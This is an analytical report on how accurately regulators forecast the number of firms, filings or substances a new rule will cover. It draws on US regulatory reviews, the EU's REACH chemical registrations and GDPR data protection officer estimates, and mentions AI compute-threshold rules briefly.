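# How accurately regulators predict how many actors a new technology rule will capture

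## What a scope estimate is and how its accuracy is measured

A scope estimate is a forecast of how many firms, products or filings a new rule will cover. Officials usually make one when they write the rule. It tends to be buried in a longer cost calculation, and few people go back to it once the rule applies. Governments have made scope estimates for industrial chemicals, personal data, company accounts and export licences. They now face the same task for advanced AI, where they may have to guess how many models developers will train with more than a fixed amount of computation.

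The trigger is the condition that brings an actor or product under a rule, such as a number of employees or a tonnage of chemicals. The unit of count is what the forecaster chose to count, such as firms, products, models, filings or people. An ex ante figure dates from before the rule applies, and an ex post figure dates from after. Trade associations and researchers also publish figures that later writers misattribute to the regulator. The source matters because an industry body lobbying against a rule has reasons to forecast differently from the agency that drafted it.

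### Where the estimates appear

In the United States, Congress requires some scope estimates by law. Under the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980, an agency that proposes a rule must estimate, "where feasible", how many small entities the rule will apply to (United States Code, *Initial regulatory flexibility analysis*, 2024). With the final rule, the agency must give an estimate again or explain why it has none, according to the text on GovInfo, the federal publishing site.

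The Paperwork Reduction Act also requires agencies to estimate how many respondents will have to fill in forms, keep records or disclose information. An agency needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to impose identical questions or record-keeping duties on ten or more persons. *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the agency to publish the estimated number of likely respondents, how often they will respond and the total yearly burden. A requirement in a rule of general applicability is treated as reaching at least ten persons even if it reaches fewer, so an agency that expected such a rule to cover five companies would still have to publish a respondent count.

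For major rules, broadly those with an economic effect above $100 million a year, agencies also prepare a regulatory impact analysis of benefits and costs. OMB's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* (2005) calls such a forecast "no more than an informed guess".

In the European Union, the scope estimate is part of the impact assessment that the European Commission prepares for its more important proposals. The Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) includes the EU Standard Cost Model among its methods. As Torriti explains, the general version of that model calculates the cost of a reporting duty by multiplying a price (an hourly tariff times the hours the task takes) by a quantity (the number of affected businesses times the number of times a year each must do the task). A technical annex from the UK government uses the same formula, and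 US agencies multiply respondents, frequency and time per response to get "burden hours" (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Because the number of actors multiplies everything else in these formulas, a forecaster who expects a third of the true number will estimate a third of the true cost, even if the wages and hours are exactly right.

The EU may soon change how often it produces scope estimates. In *A simpler, clearer & better enforced EU rulebook* (2026), the European Commission promised to produce impact assessments for more initiatives and to make them more focused. A critic in Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, replied that the reform lends legitimacy to the Commission's growing practice of cutting assessments short. If the critic is right, more EU laws will have no scope estimate to check.

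Agencies use the count mainly to estimate costs, but it also indicates how many filings their staff will have to read. When federal agencies estimate what a collection of information will cost the government, they may include support staff and overheads, according to *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The count also helps an agency judge whether a rule is proportionate. The agency has to discuss alternatives for small entities, such as lighter duties, longer timetables or a full exemption, and it can hardly weigh these without some idea of how many small entities there are.

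Different errors matter for each of these uses. Regulators planning staffing need to know how many filings will arrive, regardless of who sends them, but to judge whether a rule is proportionate they need to know how many firms have a duty under it, including those that don't file.

### The arithmetic

In its simplest form the forecast is a product:

predicted filers = population × share that meets the trigger × share that complies

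Officials mostly estimate the population from data they already hold. GAO found that the Department of Agriculture forecast food-assistance applicants from past years' numbers, and that the Department of Transportation took its count of truck and bus drivers from a pocket guide of official statistics. This works for activities that governments have counted for decades, but a new technology often has no such record. The share of the population that meets the trigger is even harder to estimate, because it may depend on how firms and courts will interpret wording that nobody has applied yet. A forecaster who leaves out the last factor, compliance, in effect assumes it is 100%. OMB expects agencies to allow for non-compliance where it is a significant concern, but in 2005 it reported only that some analyses did so.

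Once the rule applies, the count acquires an extra term:

actual filers = population × true share that meets the trigger × true share that complies + precautionary filings

A precautionary filing is a registration or notice from someone who may not be required to file. It makes sense when the rule is vague about who must file, the form is cheap to submit and the penalty for failing to file when required is large.

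The accuracy ratio is the actual count divided by the predicted count. A ratio of 1 is a perfect forecast, 2 means twice as many filers as expected, and 0.5 means half as many. Both counts must use the same unit. If an agency forecasts 1,000 firms and receives 4,000 filings, the ratio is not necessarily 4, because each firm may have filed four times.

The compliance gap is the number of actors that have a duty to file but do not. It is separate from the accuracy ratio. In an invented example, an agency expects 20% of 10,000 firms to meet the trigger and 90% of those to file, which would produce 1,800 filings. Instead, 30% meet the trigger, only half of those file, and 300 other firms file to be safe. The agency still receives 1,800 filings, but the compliance gap is 1,500 firms.

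| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Firms that meet the trigger | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Of these, firms that file | 1,800 | 1,500 |
| Precautionary filings | 0 | 300 |
| Total filers | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Compliance gap | 200 | 1,500 |

The accuracy ratio is exactly 1 because three errors cancel out. There were 1.5 times as many firms with a duty as the agency expected, they complied at 0.56 times the expected rate, and precautionary filings raised the total by a factor of 1.2. The agency hired the right number of clerks, but 1,500 firms with a duty did not file, where it had expected 200, and one in six filings came from a firm with no duty.

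Nobody can learn this from the register alone, because the count of filings is a single number that depends on three unknowns. To separate them, somebody has to survey firms that did not file, audit a sample of those that did, or match the register against tax or customs records. This is why, after a rule takes effect, counts of filings are common but measurements of the compliance gap are much rarer.

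Precautionary filings can inflate the accuracy ratio most when few firms meet the trigger. In the example, about 4% of the 7,000 firms with no duty to file did so anyway. If only 100 of the 10,000 firms met the trigger, and all 100 filed along with 4% of the other 9,900, there would be 396 extra filings. An agency that had predicted the 100 perfectly would then have an accuracy ratio of about 5. The 4% would probably fall with a narrower trigger, since fewer firms would be near the threshold, but even at 1% the extra filings would roughly equal the required ones.

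### What reviews of many rules have found

The best evidence on regulatory forecasts concerns costs. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared ex ante with ex post costs for 28 rules, most of them American environmental and workplace-safety rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated only 3. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), forecasts of unit costs, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were often accurate, and those that missed were too high about as often as too low. Total cost estimates were more often too high because agencies had misjudged how much the rules would achieve, partly because they were wrong about conditions without the rule and partly because firms did not fully comply.

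These quantity results do not measure the accuracy of scope estimates alone. In an earlier working paper of the same name, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) explain that "quantity" means the reduction in emissions, which combines the number of firms under the rule with their emission rates before and after it. Of the 25 rules in that version, agencies overestimated the quantity for nine, underestimated it for four and got it about right for ten. An overestimate could mean that the rule reached fewer plants than expected, that the plants were cleaner than expected, or that the equipment did not work. The case notes contain a few plain miscounts, which nobody scored separately. A cotton-dust rule affected fewer workers than OSHA had forecast, and at the time of the study only four states had adopted an inspection programme that EPA had planned for 56 million vehicles.

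Harrington and colleagues recognized that a forecast can get the total cost right but the number of plants wrong. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, but 200 plants spend $100,000 each. The total is $20 million either way. They treat a cost forecast as accurate if the outcome falls within 25% of it, so this one would count as accurate even though its accuracy ratio for plants is 2. Some of the real rules with accurate totals may contain similar errors, but readers can't tell from the published scores.

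OMB's 2005 review used the same 25% band for 47 federal rules issued between 1975 and 1996. OMB staff scored each rule on its benefits, costs and benefit-cost ratio, but did not score the number of firms covered.

| | Benefits | Costs | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 18 | 12 | 11 |
| Forecast too high | 19 | 16 | 22 |
| Forecast too low | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Not estimated | 8 | 7 | 0 |

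The benefits column is the closest to a measure of quantity, because it mostly records physical effects such as lives saved, and it leans heavily towards overestimates. This doesn't show that agencies expect too many firms, because a safety device that saves fewer lives than forecast produces the same score as a rule that reaches fewer workplaces. Twelve of the 18 accurate scores were for pesticide bans, where the forecast reduction is correct by definition unless the agency relaxes the ban. The last column has no gaps only because OMB treated a missing benefit or cost figure as accurate. OMB staff also disagreed with Harrington and colleagues about how to read the evidence on two of the rules that both had reviewed.

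A later review, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), has much the same gap. It covers peer-reviewed studies of 13 significant EPA regulations. Most of those studies looked at how firms complied, some at parts of the unit cost, and only a few at the total.

One explanation the cost literature offers for inaccurate counts is that forecasters leave out what they are unsure about, which biases the count downwards. Harrington and colleagues describe a 1996 study by Fraas and Lutter of five EPA hazardous-waste rules. For three of the rules, the agency had omitted a whole stream of waste, including batteries and fluorescent lamps, partly because it was unsure whether the rules would apply. Officials later decided that they did, and EPA then exempted the waste. Fraas and Lutter took the estimated saving from the exemption, $200 million, as the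 cost missing from the original forecast.

Harrington and colleagues expect the errors that remain in cost estimates to tend to be overestimates. Firms object when an agency grossly underestimates their costs, and the agency corrects the figure, but nobody has the same reason to object to an overestimate. This probably doesn't apply to estimates of the number of actors, because a firm that the agency has overlooked may not know that the rule concerns it, and so is unlikely to object. Comments on paperwork forecasts are also rare. GAO examined 161 information collections for which agencies had invited comments through a 60-day notice, and found that 35 drew any comments and 10 drew comments about the burden estimate.

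Paperwork estimates ought to be the best place to test scope forecasts, because each one contains a respondent count, but OMB publishes revisions to them as a total in hours. That total doesn't show how much of the revision came from more respondents and how much from longer forms. For fiscal year 2017, OMB (2020) reported that changes in agency estimates had added 61.65 million hours to the national burden, more than the 44.8 million that agencies added by their own decisions. Agencies could often compare the number of respondents they expected with the number they got, because OMB can approve a collection for three years at most and an agency that wants to continue it must then submit a new request.

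Estimates of time per response can change greatly. GAO reports that the Food and Drug Administration raised its estimate of how long a pharmacist needs to hand over a medication guide from 5 seconds to 3 minutes, a factor of 36, after a distributor commented.

GAO audited 200 large collections at four agencies and examined eight of them closely. In one error involving the number of actors, the Department of Agriculture used the wrong respondent count for a food-labelling rule and overstated the burden by 171,444 hours. The auditors found the error by checking the department's arithmetic against its stated assumptions. This tests whether the documents are consistent, but a consistent estimate can still be wrong by a factor of ten about how many people will file.

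All of these reviews have a selection problem. OMB calls its 47 rules, fewer than a tenth of the major rules of the period, a "convenience sample" and notes that federal agencies have no general duty to validate their forecasts. Harrington and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts to find their cases. Several were sure that detailed evidence existed for a particular rule, but the researchers could not find it. Eight of the 25 rules in their final sample used economic incentives such as tradable permits, though such rules are a tiny share of regulation. The researchers worried that they had picked rules especially prone to cost overestimates.

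Selection bias is probably worse for counts of actors, since nobody has even a convenience sample. Cases become known when a registry overflows or far fewer actors file than expected. Nobody has reason to write about a forecast of 1,000 followed by 1,050 filings. Well-known misses can therefore show how a count goes wrong, but not how often regulators miss. They also leave out cases where large errors cancel. The agency that forecast 1,800 filers and received 1,800 would not be on a list of failures, and its 1,500 missing firms would go unrecorded.

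## Chemical registration under REACH: one rule, three different errors

Scope estimates can be checked unusually fully for REACH, the EU's regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. Officials forecast its coverage in three different units, and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which keeps the register, published the actual count for each. The accuracy ratio was about 15 for the preliminary notices that firms filed in 2008, about 0.7 for the substances they eventually registered, and almost exactly 1 for the registration dossiers.

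### How registration worked

Older EU law divided chemicals by date. Firms had declared 100,106 "existing" substances as on the market in September 1981, and they could keep selling most of these without testing them. Anything newer had to be tested before it was sold in volumes above 10 kg. The European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001) proposed a single system for both. It estimated that 30,000 existing substances were still on the market in volumes above one tonne, and people were still measuring REACH against that number in 2018.

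REACH requires a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year to send ECHA a dossier on the substance's properties and uses. Without a registration, the company cannot sell the substance in the EU. Each company counts only its own tonnage, so if two importers each bring in 600 kg a year, neither has to register, though together they import more than a tonne.

Firms already selling existing substances could delay submitting a dossier by pre-registering between 1 June and 1 December 2008, a step that *REACH: Toward the Safer Management of Chemicals* describes as simple and free. A firm gave the substance's name, its inventory numbers and a tonnage band, and could then keep trading until a later deadline. A firm that missed the window had to stop making or importing the substance until it had submitted a full dossier. Firms that had pre-registered the same substance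 then joined a forum to share test data and costs.

The deadline for full registration was 30 November 2010 for substances at 1,000 tonnes a year or more and for smaller amounts of the most hazardous ones. It was 31 May 2013 for 100 to 1,000 tonnes and 31 May 2018 for 1 to 100 tonnes. Every company had to file its own registration, even when several relied on the same data, so one substance could have many dossiers.

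| Unit of count | Forecast | Forecaster and date | Outcome | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registrations | 180,000–200,000 | European Commission, June 2008 | about 2.75 million | 14–15 |
| Substances | 30,000 | European Commission, 2001 | 21,551 by June 2018 | 0.72 |
| Dossiers | 90,000 | ECHA cited it in June 2018, without a date | 88,319 by June 2018 | 0.98 |

The exact 2018 totals come from 3E, a compliance consultancy. ICIS, a chemicals news service, attributes the 30,000 to ECHA, but ECHA did not exist until 2007.

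### Fifteen times too many notices

The British magazine Chemistry World reported in December 2008 that the Commission had expected 180,000 to 200,000 pre-registrations when the window opened in June. A week after the window closed, the count was 2.6 million, and it later reached about 2.75 million. ECHA's *Companies submitted over 2 million pre-registrations by the deadline* (2008) gave an earlier count of 2.2 million and described it as about fifteen times the number expected, which implies that the agency's forecast was nearer 150,000.

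Firms filed for roughly five times as many substances as predicted, and roughly three times as many firms filed for each one. According to a 2009 article in Chemistry World, the prediction was 180,000 filings for 29,000 substances, or about six firms per substance. ECHA received 2.7 million filings for more than 140,000 substances, or about 19 firms per substance.

Some distributors pre-registered the entire 1981 inventory. Azelis, a speciality chemicals distributor, pre-registered more than 100,000 substances to avoid losing the right to sell any of its mixtures. Two companies filing this many would have reached the Commission's forecast for the whole of Europe. BASF had around 8,000 products but submitted around 40,000 pre-registrations, mainly for similar products that it both made in Europe and re-imported. ECHA's *New study inaccurate on the number of test animals for REACH* (2009) adds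 that firms filed duplicates after late legal interpretations of how the rule treated re-imported and recovered substances, and that some pre-registered alloys instead of the metals in them.

Most of these filings were purely precautionary. Filing was free and took only clerical time, while failing to file could mean halting sales, so it made sense for a firm to file even if it saw only a one-in-a-thousand chance of needing the right that filing secured.

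The underestimate strained ECHA's computer system. Half the filings arrived in the last three weeks, and near the end the agency was receiving around 200,000 a day, roughly what the Commission had forecast for the full six months. ECHA had to add capacity to the system several times and opened a web form as a back-up.

Even so, nobody knew whether every firm required to pre-register had done so. About a third of the 65,655 companies that pre-registered were in the UK, which had 12% of the chemicals output, and Germany, the UK and France accounted for 60% of the filings. Some observers suspected that firms elsewhere had not filed. An ECHA spokesman told Chemistry World that it was extremely difficult to know whether they had.

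Pre-registration was also a poor guide to how many registrations would follow. The Chemical Business Association, which represents UK distributors, surveyed members who had filed 8,000 pre-registrations and found that about 2,000 were likely to become full registrations. Its director, Peter Newport, told the European Rubber Journal that if this 25% rate applied more broadly, ECHA's original estimates would be "massively exceeded". Applied to all 2.7 million pre-registrations, the rate would have produced 675,000 registrations. By June 2018 ECHA had received about 88,000 dossiers, a little over 3% of the number of pre-registrations. The members surveyed had probably pre-registered mostly substances they handled, whereas companies that had pre-registered the whole inventory accounted for a large part of the European total.

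### Hartung and Rovida's forecast

The pre-registration count also fed a public dispute over how many substances REACH would cover. In *Chemical regulators have overreached* (Nature, 2009), toxicologist Thomas Hartung of Johns Hopkins University and consultant chemist Costanza Rovida warned that the regulation would need far more animal testing than officials had said. Their optimistic estimate was 68,000 substances. Their upper estimate, taken from the pre-registration list, was about 48,000 substances for the 2010 deadline and 53,000 for 2013.

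The estimate of 68,000 was based on the Commission's figure of about 30,000, which came from mid-1990s data. That figure was raised by 97% to account for growth in the European chemical industry, and the result was then raised by 18% to account for new EU member states. Together, the two adjustments more than doubled the starting number.

The American environmental group Environmental Defense Fund published a response, *Talk about over-reaching* (Denison, 2009). Denison accepted both growth rates but disputed how the pair had used them. An industry can double its sales by making more of the same chemicals. Firms had registered only about 4,400 new chemicals in the EU since 1981, so Denison did not see how 38,000 more could have appeared since the mid-1990s. Rovida replied in the comments below the article that not all pre-registered substances would be registered, but that a 2003 estimate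 needed updating after six years. Rovida argued that larger volumes had pushed more chemicals over the threshold and that the final text of REACH was more demanding than the draft.

ECHA made much the same objection as Denison and found no justification for tying the number of substances to economic growth or the number of member states. It stood by the estimate of about 30,000 substances but thought the true number would be slightly higher. For the 2010 deadline, it expected slightly over 9,000 substances, close to the Commission's earlier estimate of 8,730.

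The 2018 total was about a third of Hartung and Rovida's optimistic estimate, so ECHA was much closer. But ECHA also overestimated, and its forecast for 2010 was more than double the actual number. ECHA knew the pre-registration list was inflated and tried to correct for this, but its 2010 forecast was still slightly higher than one the Commission had made before the list existed.

### Substances, deadline by deadline

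Firms registered about 3,400 existing substances for the 2010 deadline. Chemistry World reported this as 28% fewer than the 4,700 that ECHA had expected. The 4,700 figure came from a recent list compiled from several industry sources, and was about half of ECHA's forecast from fifteen months earlier, in 2009. Measured against that earlier forecast, the shortfall was 62%.

| Deadline | Forecast of existing substances | Outcome | Accuracy ratio |
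|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 8,730 (Commission, during the negotiations of 2003–2006) | about 3,400 | 0.39 |
| 2010 | slightly over 9,000 (ECHA, August 2009) | about 3,400 | 0.38 |
| 2010 | 4,700 (ECHA, by late 2010) | about 3,400 | 0.72 |
| 2013 | 7,500 (Commission, during the negotiations) | 2,998 | 0.40 |
| 2013 | 3,103 (industry's stated intentions, from 2011) | 2,998 | 0.97 |
| 2018 | 25,000 (ECHA, 2017, from a Commission model of 2006) | 7,462 for the first time; 10,708 in all | 0.30 or 0.43 |

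The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) counts 5,346 substances for the first deadline, in 2010, including dossiers that arrived up to the end of 2011. Even with latecomers and new substances, the total was only 61% of the Commission's forecast.

Geert Dancet, ECHA's executive director, offered several possible reasons for the shortfall in 2010. The industry lists might have been inflated, firms preparing dossiers together might have found ways to merge them, and some companies might have recalculated their volumes and moved to a later deadline. If delay had been the main reason, the missing substances should have appeared in the 2013 or 2018 registrations, but those also fell short of the Commission's estimates.

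The Commission had expected about 2,500 of the 7,500 substances to need the full information for their tonnage. Most of the rest were probably intermediates, which a plant makes only to turn into other chemicals and for which REACH requires much less information. The 2013 figures show that firms registered 1,998 substances for general use, about 80% of the 2,500 expected, but only about 1,000 others, or 20% of the remaining 5,000. The categories do not match perfectly, but the forecasts seem to have been reasonably good for products that firms sell openly and poor for chemicals used inside the industry.

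### Asking firms what they planned

For the 2013 deadline, ECHA tried the more direct method of asking pre-registered firms which substances they meant to register. It began asking in November 2011 and updated its list of those substances as replies came in. ECHA's *REACH 2013* (2013) compares the answers with the actual registrations.

Firms at first named up to 4,001 substances for registration. Of these, 873 were already on the register from 2010, and firms later withdrew another 25, which left a forecast of 3,103 new substances. Firms had registered 2,998 at the deadline, for an accuracy ratio of 0.97. This was much more accurate than any other substance forecast under REACH.

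The list was much less accurate about which substances firms would register than about how many. By the deadline, firms had registered 2,170 of the 3,103 announced substances but not the other 933. They had also registered 828 that nobody had announced. So about 30% of the announced substances were missing, and about 28% of the registered ones were unannounced. These errors almost cancelled out, which gave an agency hiring staff an accurate forecast of the total. A manufacturer using the list to check whether a particular ingredient would still be on sale would have been wrong much more often.

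If ECHA had used the first 4,001 without the clean-up, the accuracy ratio would have been 0.75, mainly because firms had named substances that were already on the register.

### The last deadline

ECHA expected the 2018 deadline to be the largest. In its January 2015 roadmap, it forecast up to 70,000 registrations for 2018 alone, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The ECHA Expects Up to 70,000 Registrations of Little Known Chemicals* (2015). By 2016 ECHA had lowered the forecast to a maximum of 60,000. Its *Preparations for the 2018 REACH Registration deadline* (2017) kept that number, for about 25,000 substances. A footnote splits the 60,000 into 50,000 registrations for the deadline and 10,000 updates of older ones.

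Firms submitted 33,363 dossiers for the deadline, according to ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018). That is 67% of the 50,000 and 48% of the 70,000. ECHA's *General Report 2018* (2019) put the agency's intake at 47% of its forecast. That figure compares all dossiers received during the calendar year, including updates, with the full 60,000, so it leaves out the more than 12,000 registrations for the deadline that ECHA had received by November 2017.

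The staged deadlines, a design that AI rules could borrow, had given ECHA two chances to correct the forecast. The agency reviewed it in 2017 and kept it, partly because the numbers of registrations in 2010 and 2013 had been "extremely close" to the Commission's estimates. That may have been true of dossiers, but the number of substances registered was about 40% of the Commission's estimate both times. ECHA also said that surveys of firms' intentions in several countries had found nothing to justify a revision.

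Progress reports in the final months wrongly suggested that registrations would exceed ECHA's forecast. In November 2017 registrations were 13% ahead of what ECHA had expected by then. *2018 registration deadline* (Viñas 2018), a presentation by an ECHA official, put them 17% ahead in January 2018 but noted that the number of substances remained low. Four months later the total was a third below the 50,000. ECHA had expected the largest peak just before the deadline, as with earlier deadlines, but the final rush was evidently smaller than it had expected.

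The substance count was the better warning because several firms can register the same substance. ECHA forecast 50,000 registrations for 25,000 substances, or two per substance, but completed registrations averaged three. Firms clustered on familiar chemicals, with 214 registrations for ethanol alone. If one of those firms dropped ethanol, the number of registrations would fall by one but the number of substances would stay the same. Both would fall by one if an obscure dye lost its only supplier.

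The same effect helps explain why the ten-year dossier total nearly matched its forecast while the substance total fell short. The forecast of 90,000 dossiers for 30,000 substances implies three per substance. The actual average was 4.1, so 28% fewer substances than forecast produced only 2% fewer dossiers.

However, the two numbers may match partly because they cover different things. Firms filed about 20,000 dossiers for the 2010 deadline, 9,000 for 2013 and 33,000 for 2018, or 62,000 in all. The other 26,000 or so in the total of 88,319 must have come from other sources, such as new substances, which have no grace period, and companies that entered a market between deadlines. The 90,000 seems to have covered only the three deadlines, since 20,000 and 9,000 plus the 60,000 that ECHA expected for 2018 make 89,000. If so, the like-for-like accuracy ratio is about 0.7.

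ECHA's workload did not fall along with the number of dossiers. The agency had budgeted for 1,900 inquiries in 2018 but handled 6,143. A firm must submit an inquiry before registering a substance it has not pre-registered, and newcomers could no longer pre-register because late pre-registration had closed in 2017.

### Why so many substances never arrived

The headline shortfall, 21,551 substances against a forecast of 30,000, probably understates the error, because the forecast referred to existing substances and the register also includes new ones. Substances that firms had notified under the older law also count as registered, and ECHA (2017) lists them separately from the 11,839 in new REACH registrations. The running totals in ChemistryViews' *21,551 Chemicals Registered on EU Market* had already reached 12,706 by 2013, so they almost certainly include the older group. Counting only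 the existing substances that firms registered for the first time at each deadline gives about 13,900, or 46% of the forecast.

This would explain why Marko Susnik of UEAPME, the European association of small and medium-sized enterprises, said in 2018 that registrations would cover "not even half" of the 30,000, a remark that otherwise looks wrong. According to the Food Packaging Forum, Susnik found no convincing argument that the estimate was wrong and concluded that companies required to register had not done so.

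ECHA's preferred explanation for the gap was that the market had changed. Christel Musset, its director of registration, told ICIS that the forecasts were about 15 years old and described the market of that time. Susnik found it hard to believe that the market had changed so drastically, and the timing supports Susnik. By 2010, only a few years after the Commission had built its model, more than half of the expected substances were already missing. These were mostly high-volume chemicals, which manufacturers do not quickly abandon. European chemical sales had also roughly doubled since the mid-1990s. As ECHA itself had argued against Hartung and Rovida, higher sales do not prove that the number of substances grew. They do, however, make a collapse in the number unlikely.

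Musset's other explanation was that firms had decided some chemicals were not worth registering. The evidence for this one is better. Pre-registration was free, but a dossier requires data, and a firm joining an existing registration usually has to buy a "letter of access" to data that others have paid for. ECHA reported in 2017 that the price of this letter was one of the main hurdles for small firms. A year earlier, it had seen signs that companies were dropping so many chemicals that nobody might register some substances. The cost matters most for a chemical that sells only a few tonnes a year. A firm could also cut its volume to just under one tonne a year and keep selling without a registration. This would be bunching, but nobody seems to have measured how many firms did it.

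Cost also seems to have affected who filed. ECHA had expected small and medium-sized firms to make up as many as 40% of registrants in 2018, but they made up 25%. This was also lower than their 34% share in 2013, even though the 2018 deadline covered the small volumes in which such firms were supposed to be most common. When ECHA reported the shortfall, it put their share at 16%, but that was their share of registrations, and large firms file more registrations each.

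Small firms could be missing because they dropped products or because they ignored the rule. ICIS's *Europe chems ready for May REACH deadline, questions over supply chains* (2018) reports that Karin Van de Velde of the REACH Orphan Substances Consortium told a meeting that small firms often have nobody in-house to handle registration, so a salesperson or the chief executive does it in addition to their usual work. Some small coatings companies and distributors import chemicals themselves and so must register, although most of the sector only buys from suppliers who do (Milmo, 2017). Some of these importers probably did not know they had to register.

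ECHA responded to the worry about missing substances partly by noting that nobody had reported market disruption. This is some evidence that chemicals customers needed were not suddenly withdrawn. It does little to answer UEAPME's argument, because customers would see no disruption if a supplier kept selling without a registration. They would also be slow to notice the loss of an intermediate that never leaves the plant, and the 2013 forecast was furthest off for intermediates.

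The weak point in Susnik's argument is the estimate it starts from. If unregistered sales by small firms, or the cost of registering minor chemicals, accounted for most of the gap, the forecasts should have been accurate in 2010 and 2013 and inaccurate in 2018. But companies registered only about 40% of the expected substances in both 2010 and 2013, and 30% or 43% in 2018, depending on whether the count includes substances already on the register. Large companies, which are the least likely to overlook a law of this size, filed over 80% of registrations at every deadline. The most likely explanation is that the Commission's estimates were far too high from the beginning. Withdrawal and non-compliance probably made the 2018 shortfall somewhat worse, and the lower of the two 2018 ratios is consistent with both.

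Late filing explains very little of the headline gap of more than 8,000 substances. By its report for 2018, ECHA's total had risen from 21,551 substances to 22,059, an increase of about 500. ECHA planned a large enforcement project with the member states for 2019. Inspections of what firms sell could show how many of the missing substances were still on the market without a registration.

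## The GDPR: duties triggered by words that firms must interpret

Some duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018, depend on phrases such as "large scale" and "core activities". Each organisation has to decide whether these phrases apply to it, as developers must under rules that classify AI systems by judgement. REACH's one-tonne threshold was easier to check because an importer could weigh the chemical.

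Nearly all organisations handle personal data, so nobody needed to forecast how many the GDPR as a whole would cover. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012), which accompanied the first draft, defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and processing as almost any operation on it, including storage. So a plumber who keeps a list of customers' phone numbers is processing personal data.

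The uncertainty was about duties in the law that apply only to some organisations, such as the duty to appoint a data protection officer, who advises the organisation, checks its compliance and deals with the regulator. *GDPR at One Year* (Fennessy, 2019) reports that by May 2019 more than 600,000 UK organisations had registered as processing personal data, but only 32,863 had registered an officer. Forecasters had to guess this share, about 5%, from the law's wording alone.

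### How to read Article 37

Article 37 requires every public authority except the courts to have a data protection officer. Any other organisation must have one if its core activities require "regular and systematic monitoring of data subjects on a large scale" (data subjects are the people the data describe), or if they consist of large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records, religious beliefs or criminal convictions.

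On a narrow reading, a firm's core activity is what it sells. A car maker sells cars, so its personnel files don't count, however many workers it has. On a wide reading, core activities include anything the firm can't operate without, such as paying its staff. The law's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, support the narrow reading. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), an agreed amendment to the GDPR, repeats that core activities are an organisation's primary activities and not ancillary ones. But even the narrow reading has to be broadened to cover the records hospitals keep, since hospitals provide treatment rather than data but can't treat patients without records.

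The GDPR does not set a number for "large scale". A dentist with 3,000 patients might qualify, and a chain of clinics with 300,000 almost certainly does. "Regular and systematic monitoring" could cover only businesses whose main business is tracking people, such as advertising networks, or any shop with a loyalty card.

The monitoring trigger applies only when an organisation fits all three phrases, so differences in interpretation multiply. If a generous reader finds each phrase satisfied twice as often as a strict reader does, and the phrases are independent, the generous reader will count eight times as many organisations.

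### The forecasts of 28,000 and 75,000

The best-known forecasts came from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a trade body rather than a regulator. It trains and certifies privacy staff, so it had a commercial interest in a high forecast, although it described its assumptions as conservative. In 2016, soon after the European Parliament passed the regulation, it forecast that at least 28,000 data protection officers would be needed.

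| Group | IAPP's assumption | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Large non-financial firms in the EU | All firms with 5,000 or more employees, all in information and communication, and up to half in transport, hospitality and professional services | 11,790 |
| Financial institutions and life insurers | All of them | 7,761 |
| US companies | Most of those in Safe Harbor, a scheme for transferring data from Europe | 4,500 |
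| Public bodies | 19,000 large agencies, with one officer for every five | about 4,000 |

IAPP presented the 28,000 as a figure for "Europe alone", but the total includes the 4,500 US companies, so the European part is about 23,500. IAPP's later publications correctly describe the same number as covering Europe and the United States.

Some of IAPP's assumptions were generous. It assumed that every company with 5,000 employees would need an officer because of its personnel data, which treats personnel work as a core activity. It also assumed that 15% of large firms were this big, a share it had to infer from averages because Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, puts all firms with 250 or more employees in a single class. The European Commission's *Commission staff working document on small mid-cap companies* (2025) used a private database and found about 52,600 firms with 250 to 2,999 employees,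 of which only 3,600 had 1,500 or more. If 15% of large firms had over 5,000 employees, there would be more than 9,000 of them, which is hard to believe when so few firms have between 1,500 and 2,999.

These choices raised the forecast, but IAPP lowered it far more by leaving out every firm with fewer than 250 employees. It acknowledged that many of these firms would "no doubt" need an officer.

In *Study*, written for IAPP in late 2016 (IAPP later dated it 2017), Pfeifle and Heimes extended the forecast to the whole world. They raised the US figure to 9,000 data protection officers because only half the companies that expected to comply with the GDPR had taken part in Safe Harbor. The United States accounted for 17.1% of Europe's external trade, and they scaled the US figure by other countries' shares of that trade to estimate 7,568 officers for China, 3,068 for Russia and 1,688 for Japan.

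Trade is a crude measure of who handles Europeans' data. Russia sold the EU mostly oil and gas, yet the method assigned it almost twice as many data protection officers as Japan. It assigned Morocco and Israel 460 each, despite Israel's much larger software industry.

Applying the same proportion to all of Europe's external trade gives about 52,600 officers outside the EU. Adding the 23,500 inside it gives about 76,000, which is presumably how Pfeifle and Heimes arrived at 75,000. Less than a third of the officers they forecast were therefore in the EU. They also did not make clear whether 75,000 was a minimum or a maximum, since the title has "at least 75,000" and the text has "as many as 75,000".

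### Half a million organisations

A year after the GDPR took effect, Fennessy (2019) estimated for IAPP that 500,000 organisations had registered a data protection officer in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The estimate was based on 376,306 registrations received by authorities in 12 countries. For the other countries, Fennessy assumed that the share of enterprises that had registered was the same as in the 12, excluding Germany. The number of enterprises predicted registrations better than GDP did.

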